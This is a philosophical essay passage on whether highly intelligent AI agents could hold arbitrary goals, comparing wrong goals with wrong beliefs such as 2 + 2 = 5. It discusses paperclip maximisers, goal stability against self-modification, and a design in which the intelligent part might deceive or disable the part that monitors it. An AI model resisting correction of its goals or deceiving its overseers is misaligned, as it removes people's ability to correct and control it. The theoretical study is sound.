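An agent's own choice can also be evidence about mathematics. Suppose its builders know whether 1,957 is composite, and have designed the agent to press a certain button only if it is. If the agent presses the button, 1,957 is certain to be composite, so an agent that ranks policies by this kind of conditional probability would press it, even though pressing it doesn't make any number composite. An agent that considers only what its actions cause would have no reason to press it. Decision theorists disagree about which of these agents is rational. We can therefore be certain that the wish has no effect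 on what the agent does only if the agent already knows the answer or considers only the effects of its actions.

Uncertainty of this kind does not seem to restrict which goals an agent can have. Arbital reports that by early 2017 researchers had described self-modifying agents that are uncertain about mathematics, keep their goals stable, and whose goals can be chosen freely. These agents are far from practical because they need computing time roughly doubly exponential in the size of the propositions they consider.

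### Direction of fit

Believing that 24 = 5 × 5 and preferring 4 × 6 differ in what philosophers call direction of fit. A belief is meant to match the world, whereas a desire is meant to make the world match it. The idea comes from an example in Elizabeth Anscombe's *Intention* (1957), in which a man goes shopping with a list while a detective follows him and writes down what he buys. The Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Anscombe, Gertrude Elizabeth Margaret (1919–2001)* (1998) explains that the shopper corrects a mismatch by changing what is in his basket, while the detective corrects one by changing his list.

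The agent that runs out of tiles in its 5 × 5 square is like the detective, and should change its belief. An agent that prefers 4 × 6 and finds the tiles laid out 3 × 8 is like the shopper. It can move the tiles, and the existing rectangle doesn't show that its preference was wrong.

Smith (1987), in *The Humean Theory of Motivation*, used this contrast to defend the view, which goes back to David Hume, that a belief alone never moves anyone to act. Smith argued that acting for a reason involves having a goal, that having a goal means being in a state that the world has to fit, and that such a state is a desire. He concluded that every motive includes a desire as well as a belief. If this is right, learning a fact can change what an agent does only through something it already wants, or by causing it to want something new.

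Holton (2009) points out in *Belief/Desire Psychology & The Humean Theory of Motivation* that the conclusion of this argument is trivial if "desire" means anything that gets someone to act, but may have exceptions if it means something more specific. Intentions, for instance, seem to motivate people, but people can control their intentions in a way they can't control their desires.

Smith also tried to replace the metaphor of fit with a test. A belief that something is so tends to disappear when the person has a perception that it is not so, whereas a desire for it tends to survive that perception and disposes the person to bring it about.

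In *Against direction of fit accounts of belief and desire*, Sobel and Copp (2001) argue that the test fails on either reading of "perception". If perceiving that the road is wet includes believing that it is wet, the test uses the idea of belief to explain what belief is. If it only means that the road looks wet, the test gives wrong answers. An experienced driver who sees an apparent puddle on a hot road has no tendency to stop believing that the road is dry. The test also fails for desire, since a fair-weather football fan may stop wanting a team to win as soon as it starts losing, even though the fan did desire the win.

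In one of their examples, Jim is sure that 2 + 2 = 4, and no appearance would make him doubt it. By Smith's test, this would not count as a belief. The difficulty is less serious for harder arithmetic, where people give up beliefs when they see a counterexample. For example, someone who thinks 91 is prime will probably change their mind on seeing 91 tiles in seven rows of thirteen.

Sobel and Copp agree that different standards apply to beliefs and desires. They doubt only that direction of fit can explain what beliefs and desires are. The agent that believes 24 = 5 × 5 has still made a mistake that the agent that likes 4 × 6 has not. But anyone who uses direction of fit to show that goals could never be mistaken relies on a distinction whose basis is disputed.

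### States that may be both belief and desire

Some philosophers think a single state of mind can be both a belief and a desire, and call such states "besires". Moral judgements are the usual candidates. Someone who judges that racism is wrong seems both to hold a belief, which could be true or false, and to be moved to oppose racism.

Smith objected that besires are incoherent, because no state can have both directions of fit. Holton replies that the two directions concern different things. The judgement that racism is wrong is supposed to fit the facts about whether racism is wrong, but the desire that comes with it is for there to be less racism, not for those facts to change. Holton thinks this leaves Smith with a weaker argument, that besires explain nothing that separate beliefs and desires cannot.

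*Against a Besire Theory of Moral Judgment* offers a different objection, that a change in someone's bodily condition can end the desire while the belief remains. If so, the belief and the desire were always separate states.

Alex Gregory goes further than most defenders of besires. In *Might desires be beliefs about normative reasons for action?*, he argues that all desires to act are beliefs. To want to do something just is to believe there is some reason to do it, where a reason is anything that counts in favour of doing it. He thinks this explains why desires respond to evidence. A person offered a spare plane ticket to China decides whether they want it by thinking about the sights, the food and the weather. Someone who wants to vote Conservative might stop wanting to if they saw evidence that there was no good reason to.

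On this view, the agent that prefers 4 × 6 believes it has more reason to lay the tiles that way. That belief could be false. The agent's preference would then be mistaken in much the same way as the belief that 24 = 5 × 5, even though its arithmetic would be correct.

Weakness of will is an obvious problem for Gregory's view. Sally knows that she has very good reasons to give up smoking, but she keeps smoking. Gregory answers that she does want to stop, but her desire is failing to motivate her. So even if desires are beliefs about reasons, an agent could have the correct beliefs and still not act on them.

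McCormack (2023) argues, against Gregory, that desiring to do something is more like perceiving it as good. Perceptions often persist despite contrary evidence. A stick half under water still looks bent to someone who knows it is straight, and a person may likewise go on wanting something after concluding there is no reason to want it.

If humans had besires, that would not refute the orthogonality thesis, which requires only that some possible agent has the goal in question. Gregory's view is a greater challenge because it is about what desire is, so it applies to anything that has desires. On this view, a paperclip maximiser would have to believe that there is reason to make paperclips. A defender of the thesis could accept this and say that the belief might be false. Or they could say that the maximiser has no desires in Gregory's sense but still chooses whichever plan yields the most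 paperclips, which would make it just as dangerous.

### The correct heaps and the correct nests

Yudkowsky's story *Sorting Pebbles Into Correct Heaps* (2008) is about a species, the Pebblesorters, who care above all about making correct heaps of pebbles. They can't say what makes a heap correct, but the reader can work out that the correct heaps are those with a prime number of pebbles.

An early leader, Biko, declares a heap of 91 correct, and his followers build many more. Centuries later everyone agrees that 91 is incorrect, and they scatter the heaps. Two countries then fight a nuclear war over heaps of 1,957. The war ends when a philosopher puts a heap of 19 next to a heap of 103. A few relativists say that correctness is only a matter of fashion.

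When the Pebblesorters are about to build artificial intelligence, the relativists warn that it might decide heaps of 8 are correct. Most Pebblesorters find this ridiculous. They think any mind clever enough to be dangerous would see at a glance which heaps are correct. Even if Biko had built an AI to make heaps of 91, they say, it would eventually have noticed its error and rewritten its goal to favour a number like 101 or 103.

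The Pebblesorters are right that a superintelligence would know that 91 = 7 × 13, but wrong to think that this would change its goal. Biko's AI wants heaps of 91, whether or not 91 is prime. Biko's followers, by contrast, wanted correct heaps and thought that 91 was correct, so their descendants had a reason to stop when they learned otherwise. The followers' mistake was like that of the agent that marks out a 5 × 5 square for 24 tiles.

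One reader of *Sorting Pebbles Into Correct Heaps* objected that a superintelligence programmed to make "correct" heaps would realise that the Pebblesorters mean prime ones, and would make those. Another replied that humans can also tell that a heap of 8 is incorrect by the Pebblesorters' standard, yet don't spend their lives sorting pebbles. Both could be right, because the first reader was imagining an AI whose makers had given it the goal of doing what they meant, and the second was pointing out that an AI can understand their standard without having that goal.

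Yudkowsky and the AI researcher Nate Soares use a similar example in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), about birdlike aliens who feel that a nest ought to contain a prime number of stones. Their conversation continues in the online supplement *Orthogonality*, where one of the birds worries that their standard must be arbitrary if other species do not care about correct nests. The other disagrees because she thinks that "thirteen is correct, nine is incorrect" is a true answer to a question that their nature leads them to ask. In her view, aliens who build other kinds of nest are not asking that question, so they are not giving a different answer to it.

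She compares this to humour. An alien could learn to predict which jokes the birds will find funny without finding them funny itself. Her friend suggests that a species rich enough to travel between stars could build correct nests with a tiny share of its resources. She replies that this makes no difference, because correct nests would not be even a low priority for that species.

Arbital describes the paperclip maximiser in the same way. When it takes a person apart for raw materials, it never considers the value of human life, so it is not disagreeing with anyone about that value.

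In both stories, whether a number is prime is an objective matter, and a mind can know the answer without caring about it. The stories therefore refute the idea that objectivity alone makes a standard motivate every mind that understands it.

### If final goals can be mistaken

A moral realist can agree with all of this about prime numbers. Readers find the Pebblesorters funny because they are sure that prime heaps do not matter. The realist can say that the readers are right and the Pebblesorters are wrong about what is worth pursuing, even when their arithmetic is perfect. The stories show that primality need not motivate other minds, but not that the same is true of suffering, which seems to many people to matter in a way that primality does not.

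If final goals can be mistaken, then wanting only paperclips is more like believing that 24 = 5 × 5 than like preferring 4 × 6 to 3 × 8. Someone who says that goals, unlike beliefs, are free to vary assumes that no final goal is mistaken, which the realist denies.

Direction of fit does not settle this. Anscombe's shopper should change his basket when it does not match his list, but he may also have written the wrong list. A follower of Hume would say a list can be wrong only relative to something else the shopper wants, such as a good dinner. The realist thinks this chain of wants can end in something not worth wanting.

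People can be at fault for failing to ask a question as well as for answering it wrongly, so it is also not a complete answer to say that the paperclip maximiser never asks what is valuable. Yudkowsky and Soares accept, in a footnote, that it can make sense to tell a human "I think you are valuing the wrong things". They explain that humans have preferences about their own preferences, which such an argument might engage. A machine that only wants to make titanium cubes would have no such preferences, so the argument would not move it. The realist can reply that the truth of a criticism does not depend on whether it moves the person who hears it.

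However, the realist needs much more than this reply to refute the orthogonality thesis. If a criticism can be true without motivating anyone to change, then an agent could have a mistaken goal and keep it, just as agents can have false beliefs. An agent that believes 24 = 5 × 5 will keep running out of tiles until it corrects itself, but a paperclip maximiser with a mistaken goal can make all the paperclips it planned to make without the results revealing the mistake.

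The realist can point out that some mathematical errors are like this too. A false belief about the factors of an enormous number might never spoil anyone's plans, yet a good mathematician could still discover the error by reasoning. The comparison counts against the thesis only if a sufficiently intelligent agent could discover errors in its final goals in a similar way, and would then change those goals.

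## Whether the same arguments would support minds that believe 2 + 2 = 5

An argument proves too much if the same reasoning would also establish something false. The counting argument has this fault, because it equally supports the existence of paperclip maximisers and of integers with two prime factorisations. On Arbital, Yudkowsky checks the other arguments for the orthogonality thesis for this fault by replacing "wants paperclips" with "believes 2 + 2 = 5" in each one and seeing whether it still works. An argument that still works gives little reason to think that a highly intelligent agent could want only paperclips, since hardly anyone thinks such an agent could believe that 2 + 2 = 5.

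### Arguments that work for either kind of mind

Yudkowsky's 2008 essay *No Universally Compelling Arguments* adds an argument from physical causes to the argument from counting. Suppose that a transistor in some mind outputs +3 volts when the mind accepts a certain argument. An engineer could build an almost identical mind in which a little grey man climbs out from under the transistor at that moment and changes the output to −3 volts. Every judgement has a physical cause, and a mind with different causes inside it will judge differently. So however convincing people find an argument, some possible mind rejects it.

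The same arguments apply to beliefs as much as to goals. Chris Hallquist's post *No Universally Compelling Arguments in Math or Science* (2013) describes possible minds that reject modus ponens, the rule that lets people infer B from "if A then B" and A. Other minds expect that the more often something has happened, the less likely it is to happen again. They keep using a method that has never worked because they take its past failures as evidence that it will work next time. Another mind learns nothing from the balls it draws from an urn. It is sure that a monkey filled the urn by picking each ball independently, with a one in four chance of picking red, so after drawing three red balls in a row it still thinks the next has a one in four chance of being red.

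A commenter on Hallquist's post points out that "universally compelling" can mean convincing to every possible mind or only to every sufficiently sane and intelligent one. No argument could be compelling in the first sense, but the evidence for relativity might be in the second. The orthogonality thesis is about intelligent minds, but the grey man example shows only that a mind could reject 2 + 2 = 4, or prefer paperclips to a cure for cancer. It doesn't show that such a mind could be any good at getting what it wants.

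One argument inspired by Hume has the same weakness as the counting argument. When a mind judges that curing cancer is better than making paperclips, some process inside it makes the comparison, and a different mind could contain a different process. Yudkowsky accepts that all of this is equally true when a mind judges that 2 + 2 = 4. So this argument too supports at most the "ultraweak" version of the thesis.

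### Hume's gap between is and ought

Hume noticed that writers on morality moved from claims about what is to claims about what ought to be without explaining how. "It is sunny" does not imply "I ought to go outside" without a further premise, such as "it is good to get some sunshine." Philosophers still argue about whether an "ought" can be derived from facts alone. Yudkowsky's argument depends only on the weaker claim that people can settle factual questions without first settling what ought to be. For example, someone can find out whether it is sunny without deciding whether to go out.

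An agent could work out how many paperclips each plan would produce, and which plan would produce the most, without any view about what is good, because these are factual questions. As Yudkowsky puts it, there is no tiny "better than" relation among the quarks, so changing how an agent ranks outcomes need not change its predictions about quarks.

The argument does not support minds that believe 2 + 2 = 5, because agents use arithmetic to make predictions. An engineer who changed an agent's answer to 2 + 2 could not expect its forecasts to stay the same.

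### Swapping the goal and corrupting the arithmetic

The rule for choosing by expected score makes the difference precise. An agent chooses the policy π with the highest value of

E[U | π] = Σ P(o | π) × U(o).

The probabilities P contain everything the agent believes about the results of its policies, and U contains what it wants.

Suppose an agent controls a truck with an empty tank and two cans of fuel, each holding two litres. It can make one trip to one of three depots, and it gets nothing if it runs out of fuel on the way.

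| Depot | Fuel needed | Paperclips from the wire there | Patients treated with the medicine there |
|---|---|---|---|
| North | 4 litres | 1,000 | 1 |
| South | 4 litres | 10 | 50 |
| East | 5 litres | 5,000 | 200 |

An agent that adds correctly gives probability 1 to reaching North or South, whichever it sets out for, and probability 0 to reaching East. If U counts paperclips, the expected scores for North, South and East are 1,000, 10 and 0, and the agent goes North. If U counts patients, the scores are 1, 50 and 0, and it goes South. The probabilities are the same in both cases, and the two agents would give identical answers to any question about fuel, distance or cargo.

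Suppose the agent thinks that two litres and two litres make five. It assigns probability 1 to reaching East and expects 5,000 paperclips or 200 patients, but it runs out of fuel. The mistake ruins the trip whichever goal the agent has.

This holds for every U. Let P be the accurate probabilities and Q a distorted version. An agent that uses P picks the policy with the highest expected score under P, so an agent that uses Q cannot do better on average and will often do worse. False beliefs therefore tend to make an agent do worse by its own standard. Changing U does not have this effect. The agent that treats patients makes fewer paperclips, but paperclips don't count toward its score.

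One false sum also implies many others. If 2 + 2 = 5, then 4 = 5. Subtracting 4 from both sides gives 0 = 1, and multiplying by any number n gives 0 = n. Every number then equals every other, so a prediction of five litres no longer rules out four. An agent could refuse to draw these conclusions, or use correct sums when something depended on them, but then it is doubtful whether it believes that 2 + 2 = 5 or only repeats it. The rule for choosing policies also involves addition, so the agent could misjudge a plan even if all its probabilities were right.

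A strange goal can hide a false belief. If the agent with bad arithmetic placed no value on anything from East, it would go North as a competent paperclip maximiser would, but only by coincidence. A fourth depot five litres away would expose the mistake, unless the agent happened to place no value on that depot either.

### Paying for paperclips and paying for false sums

A paperclip maximiser does not have to value knowledge to do good science. Some people expect it to neglect electromagnetism because it has no curiosity and would only want to look at paperclips. Yudkowsky replies with the argument from instrumental convergence, which is that if these people can see that studying electromagnetism would lead to more paperclips, an agent at least as clever can see it too.

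A paperclip maximiser can make up for its lack of curiosity by recognising that research is useful. The same approach doesn't work for an agent that believes 2 + 2 = 5, because even if it recognises that the right answer would be more useful, it still has to find out what that answer is.

The argument from search tractability gives a similar result. It relies on the aliens who pay for paperclips, and on the fact that good plans for making paperclips are no harder to find for an agent that wants paperclips for their own sake. If the aliens instead paid people to believe that 2 + 2 = 5, people could easily say it, but most could not believe it. If the aliens paid them to plan as though it were true, their plans would fail, for example because their trucks would run out of fuel. Unlike paying people for paperclips, this would make them worse at planning.

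Geraschenko objected that the tractability argument compares how hard it is to accomplish different goals, not how hard it is to hold them. Armstrong's example of the gunman who sets someone a trivial task seems open to the same objection, since the victim's own goal is to stay alive. But Armstrong proposes combining the gunman and the victim in a single program. One part would measure progress towards the goal and punish or erase the rest if progress was too slow. It would only need to tell whether things were going well, so it would not have to be clever. The other part would supply the intelligence and care above all about surviving.

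A program like this could have any goal that a simple process can measure. It might be unstable, since the intelligent part would have a motive to deceive or disable the part with the gun. Armstrong suggests that if the intelligent part were at all like a human, it would soon adopt the goal as its own, and the threat would become unnecessary.

### The murder pill

Yudkowsky also imagines offering Gandhi a pill that would make him want to kill people. Gandhi refuses because he expects that he would then commit murders, which his current values oppose. Similarly, a paperclip maximiser would refuse to rewrite itself to care about sapient life because it would expect fewer paperclips to result. A goal is reflectively stable if an agent that could rewrite itself would choose to keep it.

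Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016) modeled this mathematically in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*. In their model, an agent chooses at every step what to do and which utility function to have next. They compared three kinds of agent, using the example of a program that plays chess through a text interface. A bug lets the program type a command that gives it the highest possible utility whatever happens on the board.

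- A hedonistic agent judges the future by the utility function it will have at the time. It types the command, and then has no reason to play well.
- An ignorant agent judges the future by its current utility function but does not foresee that changing itself will change what it does later. It is indifferent between typing the command and not typing it, so it might damage itself by accident.
- A realistic agent judges the future by its current utility function and foresees the effects of changing itself. It sees that it would win fewer games after typing the command, so it doesn't type it.

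Everitt and colleagues proved that any change a realistic agent makes to itself leaves its actions optimal by its original utility function. Their result strengthens one from Bill Hibbard's *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011), which they read as showing only that some optimal policy leaves the agent unmodified. The proof is the same whether the utility function counts paperclips or happy people.

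The theorem assumes that the agent knows what every possible modification would do. It also assumes that the environment does not react to the modifications, which excludes the earlier examples of a paperclip maximiser changing its goal so that Alice will trust it or others will not blackmail it.

Yudkowsky tests this argument by replacing the goal with a belief. He imagines someone who thinks the sky is green and refuses to be changed into someone who thinks it is blue, because they think they would then believe something false. This seems to make all beliefs as stable as goals. He answers that someone who thinks the sky is probably green, but might be blue, has a reason to look up and believe what they see. A paperclip maximiser also has reasons to look at the world, but nothing it sees gives it a reason to want something other than paperclips, because wanting something else would not produce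 more of them.

This answer does not cover an agent that is completely certain. Bayes' rule gives the probability of a hypothesis H after evidence E as

P(H | E) = P(E | H) × P(H) / P(E),

so if P(H) is 0 at the start, no evidence will ever raise it. Suppose the agent with the truck is certain that two cans of two litres always yield five litres. If it ran out of fuel, it would have to blame a leak. It would also refuse a pill that corrected its arithmetic. It expects 5,000 paperclips from going East, and it expects that after taking the pill it would go North and make only 1,000.

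A disastrous belief can therefore be as stable as a goal, which supports Geraschenko's reply to the argument from stability. He said the argument shows that agents that can modify themselves will try to preserve their preferences, "but not that they can become arbitrarily powerful while doing so". His example was an agent that might carefully preserve its circular preferences even though they make it lose money. Stability is a good answer to people who expect a paperclip maximiser to reason its way out of its goal, but it is not evidence that the agent could also be powerful.

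### Agent designs that take any goal

A more direct way to show that powerful agents could have arbitrary goals is to describe some. AIXI is a theoretical agent with unlimited computing power. It starts with a prior, which assigns a probability to every environment that a computer could simulate, and it chooses the actions with the highest expected reward. Armstrong says that AIXI and related designs work for "whatever utility function is plugged into them", although AIXI's goals can concern only its sensory input. Yudkowsky knows of no otherwise effective design that lets its builder choose what the agent believes 2 + 2 equals.

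However, AIXI's builder has to choose its prior. In *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, Leike and Hutter (2015) studied the effects of a bad choice. They scored an agent's intelligence from 0 to 1 by the reward it would obtain across all computable environments, weighted by a fixed prior.

AIXI's goal is easy to reverse. Replacing every reward r with 1 − r turns an agent that maximises reward into one that minimises it. The minimiser gets the lowest possible score on the measure, but Leike and Hutter note that scoring very low is as hard as scoring very high. The minimiser uses the same prior as AIXI and predicts equally well, and it scores badly only because the measure counts the reward it is trying to avoid.

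Leike and Hutter describe a bad prior, which they call "dogmatic", that gives nearly all the weight to an environment where any departure from a chosen policy leads to zero reward forever. AIXI then follows the policy for as long as it expects even a small reward from it, and never discovers that departing from it would have been safe. For example, AIXI might predict only one binary digit in three correctly when it could get half of them right by guessing. With a bad enough policy, its score falls almost to the minimum, even though it is still trying to maximize reward.

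Leike and Hutter's result concerns assumptions about the environment, not arithmetic. It makes it hard to call one prior corrupt and another sound, because an agent's intelligence score depends on the prior that the measure uses. With a suitable prior, an agent that does nothing scores as almost maximally intelligent, and nobody has found a natural prior that would settle the question. The case of 2 + 2 = 5 is clearer, since two cans of two litres contain four litres whatever the agent assumed at the start.

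### Agents with limited computing power

Geraschenko objected that unlimited agents make the thesis true only when "mind space" is "broader than what we care about". Christiano thought the argument from unlimited agents was the only robust one in the article, but pointed out that it does not address efficiency.

Christiano gave examples of how orthogonality might fail for real systems. A powerful agent might contain many internal processes, some of them good at spreading themselves, and keeping them working for the agent's goal might take constant effort. An agent that did not mind what it ended up wanting could save this effort. Or even routine parts of a system might have to reflect its goals. If only a billionth of a system's storage contained information about its goals, the goals could guide its behaviour only on a large scale, so agents with complex goals would be somewhat less efficient.

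Even if Christiano is right, such a handicap might be small. He imagined two projects competing to take over the world, with the productivity of each varying randomly by about a factor of two. A project with a 5 per cent disadvantage would still be more productive than its rival about 48 per cent of the time. A false belief about addition would be a much worse handicap, since it can affect any plan that involves quantities.

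Yudkowsky replies to doubts about unlimited agents that there is no known reason why happiness maximisers should have practical versions but paperclip maximisers should not. Someone who thinks that all AIs will value sapient life has to claim that the existing designs for self-modifying agents, which need far too much computing time, can become efficient only if the goal is to protect sapient life. This reply works against the idea that all AIs will converge on one goal, but it is less effective against Christiano, who expects only that some goals may take more resources to pursue than others.

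Limited computing power also means that P and U are not completely independent. An agent that cannot think about everything has to choose what to investigate, and its choice depends on what it wants. A paperclip maximiser would probably know more about metallurgy than about medicine. Yudkowsky acknowledges this and appeals to instrumental convergence, because agents with very different goals would find much of the same science useful. Swapping U therefore need not make an agent worse at prediction, but it will change what the agent investigates.

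*The Evolutionary Origin of Values* objects that classical decision theory assumes an agent's knowledge is independent of its utility. This is a fair criticism of anyone who offers the formula as proof that the two are separate. Armstrong similarly points out that neural networks, genetic algorithms and humans have no utility function that someone could take out and replace. The truck example shows that a simple agent could have separate beliefs and goals, but it doesn't show that a trained neural network has them.

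### If goals are beliefs

A moral realist can object that separating P from U assumes that goals are not beliefs. Gregory holds that desires are beliefs about reasons. If that is right, the realist can say that the agent has a false belief when it goes North to make 1,000 paperclips instead of South to treat 50 patients. The mistake looks harmless only because the example measures the agent's success in paperclips.

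But the truck reaches North whether or not paperclips matter. To argue that the paperclip maximiser's mistake is as disabling as believing that 2 + 2 = 5, the realist would have to show that errors about value also make an agent's predictions less accurate. The realist could instead argue that whatever ability keeps an agent's arithmetic right would also correct its values. The truck example does not rule this out, because it stipulates what each agent wants.

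In Yudkowsky's view, a paperclip maximiser never considers value at all, so it has no belief about value to correct. Even when it rewrites its own code, it judges the new code only by how many paperclips it would lead to, so its success would not be evidence of whether paperclips are worth making. A realist can accept this and still doubt that a mind could be very intelligent without ever considering what is worth pursuing.

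### What a denier has to assert

Armstrong tries to put the burden of proof on people who deny the orthogonality thesis. He argues that they have to claim that there is some goal G for which all of the following are true:

- No efficient algorithm that could exist in the real world has goal G.
- A being with goal G and unlimited time, resources and intelligence would fail if it tried to design such an algorithm.
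- A highly motivated human society would also fail, even with a million years, enormous resources and great knowledge of AI.
- A human society with great resources could not achieve G however much it wanted to, and neither could any alien society.
- No pattern of reinforcement learning (training by reward) could produce an efficient intelligence with goal G, and neither could any evolutionary pressure.

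Armstrong calls these "extraordinarily strong claims". He thinks the thesis should stand, at least for theoretical agents, until someone names such a goal and gives strong arguments that it meets these conditions.

Most of the claims on Armstrong's list are less implausible if "has goal G" is replaced with "believes that 2 + 2 = 5". If this belief makes an agent inefficient, then nobody could design an efficient agent that held it, even in a million years, just as nobody could find an integer with two prime factorisations. Armstrong says that the later claims follow from the first and only illustrate how strong it is, so the length of the list is not additional evidence against someone who denies the orthogonality thesis.

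The claim about a society that wants to achieve goal G is the most useful, because people can check it without already knowing whether the thesis is true. Armstrong counts the society as an algorithm with that goal. A human society that wanted paperclips above everything else could make a great many, whereas a society that believed 2 + 2 = 5 would struggle to build anything. Someone who denies the thesis could reply that a wise enough society would stop wanting paperclips, but they would have to argue that wisdom changes goals in this way.

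### The brilliant creationist

In *The Orthogonality Thesis is Not Obviously True*, the blogger Bentham's Bulldog objects to a common defence of the thesis, that people can easily imagine an arbitrarily intelligent paperclip maximiser. He replies that people can just as easily imagine a being that reasons perfectly about everything except evolution, which it thinks is false. A few clever creationists are already somewhat like this. He still expects a superintelligent AI to accept evolution, because it could reason well in general. He thinks the important question is whether an agent 100,000 times smarter than the mathematician John von Neumann would work out that some things aren't worth doing. He puts the probability that the orthogonality thesis is true at about 50 per cent.

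His comparison is a good reply to anyone who infers what AI systems will be like from what they can imagine. It is weaker against the thesis itself, which is about what could exist. If a brilliant creationist is possible, then a mind can be extremely capable and permanently wrong about one important subject, which makes a brilliant paperclip maximiser easier to believe in. Hallquist accepted that a mind could do well in the world but be "irredeemably crazy on particular questions".

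Creationism is also easier to combine with intelligence than the belief that 2 + 2 = 5. An engineer can design bridges without a correct view of evolution, but not without adding correctly. In the comments, Bentham's Bulldog says that someone would have to be very stupid to think that 1 + 1 = 3, but not to be wrong about the orthogonality thesis. A commenter replies that an alien might start from different axioms, just as mathematicians found consistent geometries in which Euclid's parallel postulate is false, and that morality may depend on axioms too. But an alien with unusual axioms for numbers would still need ordinary addition to predict how much fuel is in two cans. It may not need human moral axioms to predict anything, except perhaps human behavior.

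We can expect a superintelligence to accept evolution because it would come across fossils and genetic evidence, and because rejecting evolution would worsen its predictions about, for example, how bacteria become resistant to antibiotics. Wanting paperclips doesn't make a paperclip maximiser's predictions worse, so Bentham's Bulldog needs to explain how else an intelligent agent could discover that paperclips are not worth pursuing. He points to mathematics, where people use reasoning to discover truths that they could not learn by observation alone.

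## Whether a capable system would discover moral facts as it discovers mathematical ones

In *The Orthogonality Thesis is Not Obviously True*, Bentham's Bulldog argues that an AI capable of taking over the world would surely know calculus, even though nobody can see or touch a number. He says it would also know that there can be no married bachelors, which is a modal fact, or a fact about what is possible or necessary. He thinks that if the system could work out facts like these, it could work out the moral facts too.

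*If Moral Realism is true, then the Orthogonality Thesis is false* reaches the same conclusion with a more general argument. More intelligent agents tend to have more true beliefs. If moral realism is correct, some truths are moral, so more intelligent agents should tend to have more true moral beliefs. But a tendency across all subjects may not hold for each one. Even a very intelligent agent could not work out what Julius Caesar ate on his tenth birthday if every trace of the meal has vanished. The argument therefore also depends on a good reasoner being able to reach the moral facts, and the comparison with mathematics gives a reason to think this is possible.

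Both arguments assume moral realism, which Bentham's Bulldog thinks is about 85 per cent likely to be true.

### Companions in guilt

Philosophers call this kind of comparison a "companions in guilt" argument. *Rationalism and the Moral Benacerraf Problem* explains that if two subjects are alike and face the same problem, a solution for one must also work for the other. Moral facts look suspicious because nobody observes them and they don't seem to cause anything, but the same is true of facts about numbers, which few people reject.

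Parfit, in *On What Matters* (2011), compared truths about reasons to truths about numbers, which are not about anything in space and time. T. M. Scanlon holds that each subject has its own standards. Clarke-Doane, in *Realism, Objectivity and Evaluation*, quotes his view that claims in a subject can be true as long as the subject is well defined and coherent and does not conflict with others, such as science. On this view, claims about numbers and reasons can be true even if neither can be found in the physical world.

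The comparison with mathematics is a good answer to someone who rejects moral facts only because nobody can observe them. It doesn't show that a reasoner who can discover mathematical facts can also discover moral ones, since the two may differ in some other relevant way.

### What a system needs mathematics for

*Ethics and observation* (Harman, 1977) describes one such difference. If you turn a corner and see children setting fire to a cat, you judge at once that it is wrong. A physicist who sees a trail in a cloud chamber, a device that makes the paths of particles visible, may think just as quickly, "There goes a proton." It is reasonable to explain the physicist's thought by assuming that a real proton made the trail. To explain your judgement, we need to assume only that the children are burning the cat and that you hold certain moral principles, perhaps because of your upbringing.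 Whether burning the cat really is wrong seems irrelevant to the explanation.

By Bayes' rule, your judgement that burning a cat is wrong is evidence about whether it is wrong only if how likely you are to make that judgement depends on whether the act really is wrong. If your upbringing would have led you to the same judgement either way, the judgement is no evidence that the act is wrong. By contrast, a physicist is much more likely to see a trail in a cloud chamber if there is a proton than if there isn't, so seeing one raises the odds of a proton.

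Mathematics is like ethics in that neither the number 12 nor wrongness has any effect on anyone's eyes. But physicists use mathematics to explain what they observe, so their observations support it indirectly. Harman thought that scientists never need purely moral assumptions to explain their observations.

Philosophers disagree about whether science needs mathematics. Hartry Field tried to restate Newton's physics without numbers. Clarke-Doane (2024), in *Replies to Carroll, Horwich and McGrath*, argues that even if science does need a mathematical theory, this is not enough to justify believing it. An AI system would not have to settle that dispute to use mathematics. A paperclip maximiser building a wire factory would have to calculate how fast its furnaces cool, and ruined wire would reveal a mistake. It would also need to know that people would try to stop it from melting down their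 cars, but not whether melting them down was wrong.

According to Pomona College's *Ethical Theory Spring 2021* (2021), Nicholas Sturgeon replied to Harman that moral facts do explain things, including why people act as they do. Peped's *Summary* describes his further objection that Harman's test treats ethics unfairly. If our moral theories were wildly wrong, we might condemn the children for burning a cat even though their act was not wrong. Likewise, if our physics were wildly wrong and vapour trails had nothing to do with protons, the physicist would still think she had seen a proton. But if our moral theories are roughly right, then had the children been doing nothing wrong, they would not have been burning the cat, and nobody would have condemned them.

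This helps people who already have a roughly correct moral theory, but it is less help to a system that has to find one. A wildly wrong physical theory will sooner or later make bad predictions, which gives physicists a reason to revise it. A system with a wildly wrong moral theory could keep predicting the behaviour of children, cats and onlookers just as well.

### Whether general reasoning carries over

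Bentham's Bulldog answers that a system able to take over the world would reason well in general. He regards instrumental rationality as only one part of rationality, and thinks an AI is no more likely to have that part alone than to reason well about everything except black holes. He adds that evolution shaped humans to reproduce partly by giving them a general ability to reason, which they used to work out that it is irrational to be indifferent to what happens to them on future Tuesdays.

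Harman notes that nobody can directly test some claims about black holes, because no signal escapes from inside. But physicists can test the theory behind those claims in other places, so a system that learned physics from falling objects and starlight would have good grounds for beliefs about black holes. The moral realist needs to say what a system could learn elsewhere that would give it similar grounds for beliefs about right and wrong.

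Pure mathematics may help the realist more, because mathematicians discover many things that nobody uses. For example, they proved that there is no largest prime. If there were, we could multiply all the primes together and add 1. Dividing the result by any prime would leave a remainder of 1, which is impossible because every integer above 1 has a prime factor. A system that learned arithmetic to make paperclips could easily find this proof, although the theorem might never help it make paperclips.

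A proof needs premises. A system could work out a great deal about how to treat animals from the premise that needless suffering is bad, and just as much about how to use wire from the premise that only paperclips matter. Each premise is internally consistent, so the system could not choose between them by logic alone.

The realist can say that good reasoners also recognise which premises are true, as mathematicians seem to do with axioms. In *Intuition and Observation*, Ash and Clarke-Doane (2023) examine the idea that intuitions support axioms as observations support laws of nature. An important difference, they find, is that scientists largely agree about what they observe, whereas mathematicians disagree about their intuitions. Moral intuitions conflict too, so an AI would need some way to tell which to trust.

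### The reliability challenge

In 1973 the philosopher Paul Benacerraf asked how people could know anything about mathematical objects if those objects have no effect on them. Field later put the problem in a form that Clarke-Doane and many others use. In Field's version, the realist may assume that our mathematical beliefs are true, and even that we have good reasons for them, but must still explain why those beliefs match the facts so well.

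We can explain why eyesight is reliable. Light travels from objects to our eyes, and animals that failed to see cliffs and predators left fewer descendants. This explanation relies on observations, so it would not convince someone who suspected that all experience was an illusion. Field asks only for an explanation of this kind for mathematics. He thinks that if nobody could give one even in principle, this would tend to undermine belief in mathematical objects.

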